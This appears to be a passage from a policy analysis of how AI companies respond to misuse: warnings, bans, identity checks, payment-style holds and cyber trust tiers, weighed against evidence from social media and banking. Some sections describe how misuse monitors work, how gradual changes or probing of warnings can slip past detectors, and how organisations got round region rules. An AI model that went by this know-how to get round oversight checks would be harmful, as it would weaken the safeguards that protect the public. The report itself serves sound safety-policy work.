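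An AI company that counts only repeat flags after a warning will mistake some evasion for compliance. To learn whether its warnings work, it needs a second way to measure abuse, such as human review of a random sample of warned accounts.

### Strikes and training courses

In February 2023, Meta made Facebook's penalties for less serious violations milder and slower to escalate. The Oversight Board (2023) had complained that the old system could be "disproportionate and opaque". According to Silicon Republic, users with up to six strikes would face only minor restrictions, such as not being able to post in groups. At seven strikes they would temporarily lose access to their accounts, and at ten they would be banned for 30 days. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, updated in November 2024, says that for most violations the first strike brings only a warning.

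Meta said its own analysis had shown that heavier penalties at the seventh strike would guide well-meaning users while still removing bad actors. It based this on a figure, reported in Adam's *Meta Makes It Easier To Avoid Facebook Jail*, that nearly 80% of users with few strikes do not break the rules again within 60 days.

YouTube introduced a one-time warning for first violations in 2019. *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reports that more than 80% of warned creators never violate YouTube's policies again. YouTube has since added short training courses. Under its current rules, a warning expires 90 days after the user completes a course, although some warnings do not qualify for a course.

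Neither figure shows that warnings work, because neither company says how many users would have stopped anyway. The Twitter experiment suggests that the share could be large. In its control group, which saw no prompts, 62% of users who had written one offensive reply did not write another during the study, compared with 64% in the prompted group. The prompt changed the behaviour of about one in 60 offenders, but if Twitter had published only the 64% figure, it would have seemed to reform nearly two-thirds of them.

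The same reasoning applies to Meta's 80% figure. If 75% of users with few strikes would have stopped without any penalty, the strikes cut repeat violations by a fifth, but if 80% would have stopped anyway, the strikes had no effect. The true share could be inside or outside this range.

Trust and safety workers also report that most offenders do not persist. In interviews for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), one participant said that many users break a rule once and stop after some education, and proposed giving them about 24 hours to undo the violation before a strike applies. Another wanted platforms to "crack down harder on repeat offenders". Both views fit a system of escalating strikes. However, platforms count accounts, so a banned person who returns under a new name looks like another first offender.

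### Explaining the decision

A warning may work better if the user understands what they did wrong. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert examined 32 million Reddit posts in a 2019 study whose abstract appears in *Transparency in moderation really matters*. According to a summary by Katsaros and colleagues, people who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. The study was observational, and communities that explain their decisions may differ in other ways from those that do not.

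Removing a comment can itself lead a user to break the rules less. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, found this effect on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, by using differences in how long volunteers took to remove comments as a comparison.

A much larger study suggests that explanations help least in the most serious cases. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removal notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They estimated the probability that each user would comply, defined as neither cutting back sharply on posting nor continuing to have posts removed. This probability averaged 0.88 after removals for formatting mistakes and 0.77 after removals for harmful or illegal content. Among users who had posted harmful content, longer explanations were associated with more resistance,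 and short messages that appealed to the good of the community with less.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that offenders in the serious category are "stoppable but not easily changeable" through the wording of messages, and recommend escalating sanctions on accounts instead. Everyone in the study had a post removed, so the study cannot establish that the notices caused the differences. Only about 1% of the notices concerned harmful or illegal content, while half concerned problems with the account itself, so the Reddit data are mostly informative about people who made trivial mistakes.

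This limits how much an AI company should expect from a well-written warning. But explanations also help wrongly accused users appeal, whether or not the explanations change anyone's behavior.

### Bans as the alternative

A ban almost certainly reduces a person's abuse of the service more than a warning does, at least until they return. Its effect on abuse elsewhere is harder to measure. Yildirim and colleagues note that some studies found less hate speech on a platform after bans, but that such studies rarely follow the banned users. According to Zhou and colleagues, research on Reddit consistently shows that banning or isolating whole communities often moves harmful behaviour elsewhere, although the two communities described in the previous section shrank when they moved.

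A ban can also deter other users. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (2025) studies Pigg Party, a Japanese service where people meet as avatars, and cites earlier research suggesting that users who see a friend lose an account become less likely to break the rules because they realise that the platform is watching. The warnings on Twitter applied this idea by naming a suspended account that the user followed. Bans by AI companies probably deter others less, because chatbot accounts are private and most users never learn that someone else has lost one.

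None of these studies randomly assigned offenders to a ban or a milder sanction, which would be hard to do ethically, so they cannot show directly which sanction does less total harm. The measured effects can still be used in the comparison of harms from the section on graded access, where an unrestrained abuser does 100 units of harm and a flagged account has an 8.7% chance of being abusive. Suppose a warning causes a legitimate user 0.1 units of annoyance.

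| Response to a flagged account (invented costs) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ban | 19.1 |
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| Warning that prevents 6.4% of the harm, as in the Twitter experiment | 8.2 |
| Warning that prevents half, as in the Facebook study | 4.4 |
| Withholding dangerous capabilities | 3.5 |

The weak warning is barely better than doing nothing. A warning becomes valuable only if its effect is closer to the effect seen on Facebook. The restriction works better still because it does not depend on the abuser's cooperation.

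### Extra checks on doubtful payments

When a payment looks suspicious, banks can also use step-up authentication, which requires an additional proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or approval in a phone app, before the payment goes through. This delays an honest customer by a few seconds but stops a thief who has only the card number.

European law makes such checks the default for electronic payments. Strong customer authentication requires at least two independent proofs, drawn from something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. Payment providers can skip it for certain payments, such as small contactless purchases or those assessed as low-risk, but they are then liable if the payment was unauthorised. This gives them a reason to weigh the customer's inconvenience against the risk of fraud. An AI company that skips a check is not automatically liable for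 the resulting harm.

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, compares fraud rates with and without strong authentication across the European Economic Area.

| Payments in 2024 | Fraud rate without strong authentication, compared with the rate with it |
|---|---|
| Cards, within the EEA | Twice as high by value and by number of payments |
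| Cards, paid to recipients outside the EEA | Three times as high by value, four times by number |
| Bank transfers | Lower |

The card figures suggest that the checks prevent fraud, but they do not come from an experiment. Providers often skip the check for low-risk payments, which would make the figures understate its benefit. Other unchecked payments, such as those a merchant initiates, may be riskier for reasons unrelated to the check, which would have the opposite effect.

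Such comparisons can mislead, as the figures for bank transfers show. Transfers without strong authentication had less fraud because many of them were between a customer's own accounts or went through secure corporate systems, which criminals rarely target. The EBA and ECB do not conclude that strong authentication causes fraud. A comparison of warned and unwarned AI users would be skewed in a similar way, because a company warns the people it suspects most.

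Criminals can also get around the check by persuading the customer to make the payment. Such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The EBA and ECB's totals imply that its value rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. The change may have other causes, but it is consistent with criminals moving to a method that identity checks cannot stop.

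For AI companies, an extra check is best suited to hijacked accounts and stolen API keys, where the abuser is not the account's owner. A scammer using their own account can pass it as easily as an honest user, because it would confirm who is using the account but not what they intend to do.

### Payment holds

UK banks and other payment providers must normally complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, they can also delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. They must generally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it. The delay gives them time to contact the customer or the police, but the existence of the rule doesn't show how much fraud such delays prevent.

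A hold works well for payments because the money has not yet left, and the bank can release it with little lasting damage if the suspicion was wrong. The bank also usually calls the intended victim, who has good reason to help once they understand the danger. An AI company that pauses a suspicious request would often have to question the person it suspects.

The pause would also need to come before the answer, because a later pause cannot take back attack instructions the user has already read. This could suit slow, high-risk work, such as a long hacking task by an AI agent, where an hour's delay for review would be a minor inconvenience to a legitimate user. It would work poorly in ordinary conversation, where even a few minutes' wait would drive people away.

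Banks also have the advantage that victims often notice missing money and report it, which helps the bank work out which alerts were right and whether a new check reduced losses. Someone who receives a scam email rarely knows whether a language model wrote it, let alone which company's, so an AI company may never learn that an account it cleared was abusive. According to Gabani, direct tests of whether methods carry over between fraud detection and moderation are among the least developed areas of research.

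### How far the results apply to AI misuse

Most offenders in the social media studies were probably impulsive or careless. Twitter designed its prompt for people who post in anger and regret it later. Some AI misuse is similar, as when a user asks for an insulting message about a colleague or does not know that a request breaks the rules. A warning is likely to be enough for these users.

Professional scammers and state groups already know they are breaking the rules and have planned for losing accounts. State groups may also use a warning to learn about the detector. No study here measures how such people respond to milder sanctions, and this gap matters because a few professionals can do most of the harm. Suppose a service has 90 careless abusers who each do 1 unit of harm and 10 professionals who each do 100. If warnings stopped all the careless abusers and none of the professionals,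 the company could truthfully report that 90% of warned abusers never offended again, but it would have prevented only 90 of 1,090 units of harm, or about 8%.

The gravity of the offence matters too. Halving the number of insults someone posts roughly halves the harm, but halving the number of questions someone asks about making a weapon may prevent nothing if the remaining answers contain what they need. A sanction that allows one more attempt is acceptable for harassment but not for weapons, unless the company also blocks the dangerous answers.

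The closest evidence on serious offenders concerns people who look for child sexual abuse material. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) tested warnings on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, and found that the content of the message could lead more people to seek help. Seeking help may be a step towards giving up the search, but it is not the same outcome. The paper also cites a study by Umbach and colleagues of the warning that Google shows after suspicious searches. When Google changed the warning's format and wording in several countries, people triggered it again less often within the same session. They may have stopped looking or switched to search terms that did not trigger it.

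These results are a reason to try warnings even when the suspected conduct is grave, as long as the company also blocks the content. They provide little evidence about people planning violence, who might reconsider after a warning or might only learn to hide their plans.

AI companies could measure how well warnings work for less serious misuse. Like Facebook, a company could compare accounts just above its warning threshold with accounts just below it, without withholding warnings from anyone who would normally get one. Reviewers who don't know which accounts were warned could then check both groups 60 days later. To detect a fall in repeat misuse from 20% to 18%, the company would need about 6,000 accounts in each group if it assigned warnings at random, and several times as many with the threshold method. Given how many accounts Anthropic bans, a company of its size should easily find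 enough cases of minor misuse.

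## Whether trust tiers admit the right people

With a trust tier, the company withholds its most dangerous capabilities until it has checked the user, so it does not rely on an abuser heeding a warning. But the check is itself a classifier that sorts applicants by their documents, work and accounts. It can refuse an honest person (a false positive) or admit someone who will misuse the access (a false negative).

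### Refusals after a successful identity check

Complaints about OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme tend to follow one pattern. Persona, the identity-checking company, seems to accept the applicant's documents, but ChatGPT then displays a message that either the identity check failed or the account does not qualify. The message does not specify which, so the applicant cannot tell what to fix.

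In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes getting this message repeatedly, although Anthropic had immediately approved them for its programme. A colleague on the same team passed OpenAI's check after trying several devices. The researcher wanted OpenAI's access for personal projects, so the two applications may have differed. They had also mistakenly applied as an organisation earlier, which may have interfered with the check. OpenAI's support staff said they could not override or explain the result.

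Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, recorded the data that OpenAI's site sent to the browser. The data listed the account as eligible before the identity check and as eligible but "failed" afterwards. The user pointed out that this does not prove a fault, since an eligible person can still fail the check. The user asked only whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly, and says support never answered.

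A lapsed paid subscription can also end access. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes losing access this way in July 2026. OpenAI told the user by email that they could renew and apply again, but the verification check then rejected the same documents it had accepted before. A technical fault or a change in the criteria seems more likely than new doubt about the user's identity.

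OpenAI has admitted one error. On 19 August 2026, approved users began reporting in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. OpenAI blamed a technical issue affecting a "limited set" of users and asked them to verify again. Several say that verification then failed, and one says the site allowed no more attempts after the third.

OpenAI gives a slightly different account on its help page, saying that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and then removed access from the affected accounts. This wording suggests that the fault may have let in people who had not met the requirements. If so, some of the later refusals were correct, because OpenAI should not have approved those users in the first place. OpenAI also judged the new applications by its current requirements, so some people may have qualified in July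 but not in August.

All these users kept their ordinary accounts, and several moved to Anthropic's programme. One first-time applicant, who paid £90 a month and wanted to check their own code for flaws, had become afraid to ask ChatGPT about security in case OpenAI closed the account.

Forum complaints cannot show how often the check fails. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier guide to its programme, acknowledges the same kind of error but gives no rate, saying only that the company expects "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly".

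### What honest applicants may lack

Some honest people cannot pass a check even when it works as intended.

| Requirement | Who may be unable to meet it |
|---|---|
| A physical photo ID | People who have only a temporary paper document or a digital ID |
| An organisation, for the higher tiers | Freelancers, students, volunteers who maintain open-source software |
| A paid plan | Researchers with little money |
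| A phone with a camera, and for OpenAI a security key | People with a broken phone, or who cannot buy a key |

The document rules come from Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An earlier version of the page let people use a computer's webcam, while the current one asks for a phone. The lack of a webcam option can matter when a phone's camera is faulty. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread about a separate check run by OpenAI, a user in that position ran out of time to verify.

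Applicants can also spend money before they are refused. One applicant to OpenAI's programme, a Russian citizen who has lived in Estonia since birth, had paid for a $100 plan and a €94 security key. Persona then repeatedly failed to verify photographs of the applicant's Estonian residence card. The error message concerned the photographs, so there is no sign that citizenship played a part.

Using a work account can be an obstacle too. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on Advanced Account Security, but says it is unavailable on accounts that an enterprise manages or that belong to a domain a company has claimed. Support suggested that one user, who had been a member since April with a work address, switch to a personal address, but the new account failed verification. Another user claims that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts. If that is true, support's advice could not have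 worked. Organisations can join the programme separately, but an employee can use that route only if the employer applies.

Anthropic's Red Team Access does not admit individuals, and member organisations must confirm that they control their staff's devices and carry out background checks. These are reasonable precautions for offensive tools, but they exclude experts who work alone, and lacking an organisation is only indirect evidence of how someone would use the tools.

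### The Russian-passport reports

In October 2026, some people lost ordinary Claude accounts after an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He says Anthropic blocked his account as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for a subscription. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. Another user lost his appeal, though he could still export his chats.

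Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. Its policy does not mention citizenship, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. The bans have at least three possible causes, and each would call for a different appeal.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What could settle an appeal |
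|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Users describe document menus they could not correct | Repeating the check |
| Region rule | Anthropic excludes people in Russia and employees of Russian companies | Proof of residence and employer |
| Judgment of misuse | A ban letter cites the usage policy | An explanation of the conduct in question |

Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that the region rule covers not only people in an unsupported country but also companies registered there, those companies' employees wherever they are, and companies controlled by owners from such a country. A Russian citizen in Georgia who works remotely for a Moscow firm is therefore ineligible, while a Russian neighbour who works for a Georgian employer is not, and checking their passports would not distinguish them.

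Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says the rule covers ownership because governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. That argument can justify excluding an honest person because of who controls their employer, but it doesn't apply to an émigré with no such employer.

Chinese citizenship alone does not appear to decide whether a user keeps an account. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that some users kept their accounts after showing a Chinese passport. One passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November.

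The passport may also have been only the last of several signals. In April, an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) said the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse. The ban letter, which a user in Georgia published, mentions "a large number of signals" and a review by staff but does not name the violation. Nobody has confirmed that the letter is authentic.

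A separate wave of bans began on 1 October. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports complaints from users in Russia itself, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The region rule more easily explains those bans, so counting them with the passport cases would exaggerate the evidence of discrimination against citizens living abroad.

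*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the June directive against use by foreign nationals, but Anthropic has not cited any such order for the October bans.

### Dangerous people who pass

An identity check can confirm who applied for an account but not who will use it later. A hardware key reduces the risk of someone else using the account because its credential is much harder to copy or steal by phishing, according to Biometric Update. For software that connects through the API, Anthropic asks organisations in its programme to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, its Defense Access tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. These measures do little if an intruder controls a logged-in member's computer or if a member willingly shares access.

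A dishonest insider has real documents and a real job, so they can pass an accurate identity check. AI companies try to address this by making the employer responsible. OpenAI's terms for organisations forbid sharing or selling trusted access and make the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. If third parties bring claims because of a breach of the terms, the customer has to cover OpenAI's losses, without the usual limit on liability. This gives an employer a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it may not deter an employee who does not care what happens to the firm, or a firm with no assets to lose.

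Limiting the number of people with access also helps. Anthropic caps the two higher tiers and lets large customers assign access by role. But on its Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, whether or not their job involves security.

Some members will be honest when they apply and change later. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes automated monitors for suspicious activity and still requires trusted users to follow the ordinary usage policies. Anthropic generally retains members' data to detect such activity, but organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without data retention, which leaves Anthropic less to examine if something goes wrong.

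Monitors also face the dual-use problem, because an authorised attack test can look just like a crime. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. This confirmation is a promise from the customer, which a member who turned to crime could break. Monitors are more likely to notice a sudden change in the kind of work or targets than a gradual one. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

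There is evidence that organisations can get past access rules, although it concerns ordinary accounts. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that several Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had used Claude Code without authorisation. The same region rule can therefore fail to exclude a large company with ample staff and money while perhaps excluding an individual because of their nationality.

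### What banks' checks can and cannot do

Banks make both errors when they check new customers. A money mule may open an account in their own name with a genuine passport. The know-your-customer check correctly identifies the person, but the passport doesn't show whether they will let criminals move money through the account. Banks therefore have to monitor transactions after opening an account, just as an AI company has to monitor trusted users.

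Banks can also refuse too many people. In 2022 the European Banking Authority warned that some banks were turning away whole categories of customers, such as asylum seekers from countries considered high-risk, without assessing each person. Refusing a category is cheaper for the bank than examining its members, but it harms the people refused. International standards against money laundering allow simpler checks where the risk is low. An AI company could similarly accept a wider range of documents for defensive tools while keeping strict checks for offensive ones.

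### How the balance depends on the capability

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for a trust tier, all with apparently legitimate reasons. Of these, 200 (2%) are dishonest or will lose control of their accounts to someone who is. A moderate check keeps out 80% of the 200 but also refuses 10% of the 9,800 honest applicants. It admits 8,820 honest people and 40 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share falls from 2% of applicants to about 0.45% of those admitted.

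The refusals are much less accurate. The check turns away 980 honest people and 160 dangerous ones, so 86% of refusals are mistaken. A refusal is therefore weak evidence against an applicant, and a company would be wrong to ban the person's ordinary account because of it.

The table compares the moderate check with a strict one that admits only 10 of the 200 dangerous applicants but refuses 30% of the honest ones. It shows the total benefit minus the total extra harm, relative to offering the capability to nobody, if the extra capability is worth 5 units to each honest member.

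| Extra harm per dangerous member | No check | Moderate check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | +9,000 | +36,100 | +32,300 |
| 2,000 units | −351,000 | −35,900 | +14,300 |

Which check is best depends on the ratio of a capability's harm to its benefit. For the milder capability, the moderate check is best because the strict one refuses 1,960 more honest people to exclude 30 more dangerous ones. For the more dangerous capability, the moderate check is worse than having no tier, and only the strict check is worthwhile. If that capability were also ten times as useful to honest members, the moderate check would again be best.

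If monitoring prevented half the harm that admitted abusers would do with the more dangerous capability, the moderate check would produce a net gain of 4,100 units instead of a loss of 35,900.

An 80% exclusion rate may be optimistic. An identity check can stop people who use false names, but insiders with real jobs and honest people whose accounts criminals later take over would probably pass. If those two groups made up half of the 200, a perfect identity check would exclude only 50%, and the company would need account security and monitoring for the rest.

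### The privacy cost

Every applicant gives up privacy, including those the company refuses. In the example, about 61 honest people submit identity documents for each dangerous person the moderate check excludes.

The information is sensitive, partly because users can't replace their faces as they could a stolen password. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) lists a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie images, that its own staff can view the records when needed, for instance to review an appeal, and that it does not train models on the data. Storing the images with Persona limits how many companies keep copies, but also makes Persona a more valuable target for thieves.

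People choose whether to apply for a trust tier. Anthropic also asks for identification from some users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. A spokesperson said this lets a small group appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. That is better than an immediate ban, but a user who depends on the account has little choice about handing over the documents.

Applicants who are refused have given up personal information without gaining access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user describes giving documents to Persona in August 2025, receiving confirmation that verification had succeeded, and still being denied OpenAI's advanced models without explanation. Some security researchers who work under pseudonyms may decide not to apply, and a company that counts only its refusals will miss them.

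### The missing figures

The only public indication found of the size of either company's programme comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, which reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its programme to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people applied, how many it refused, how many refusals it later found to be mistaken, or how many approved members misused their access or lost control of their accounts. By 12 November, Anthropic had also released no total for its wider identity checks or the account closures that followed them.

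To check whether it is refusing the right people, a company could take a random sample of refused applicants, offer them another way to prove who they are and what they do, and count how many then qualify. The refusal rate alone would show little, because a programme that refused 20% of applicants could be excluding criminals or people with poor cameras. The company would also need to report technical failures separately from decisions about risk.

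Misuse by approved members is harder to measure because it should be rare. Even if a company carefully audited 3,000 randomly chosen members and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. That rate might be too high for a tool that could help one person attack a power grid, but it would probably be acceptable for one that helps people repair their own software.
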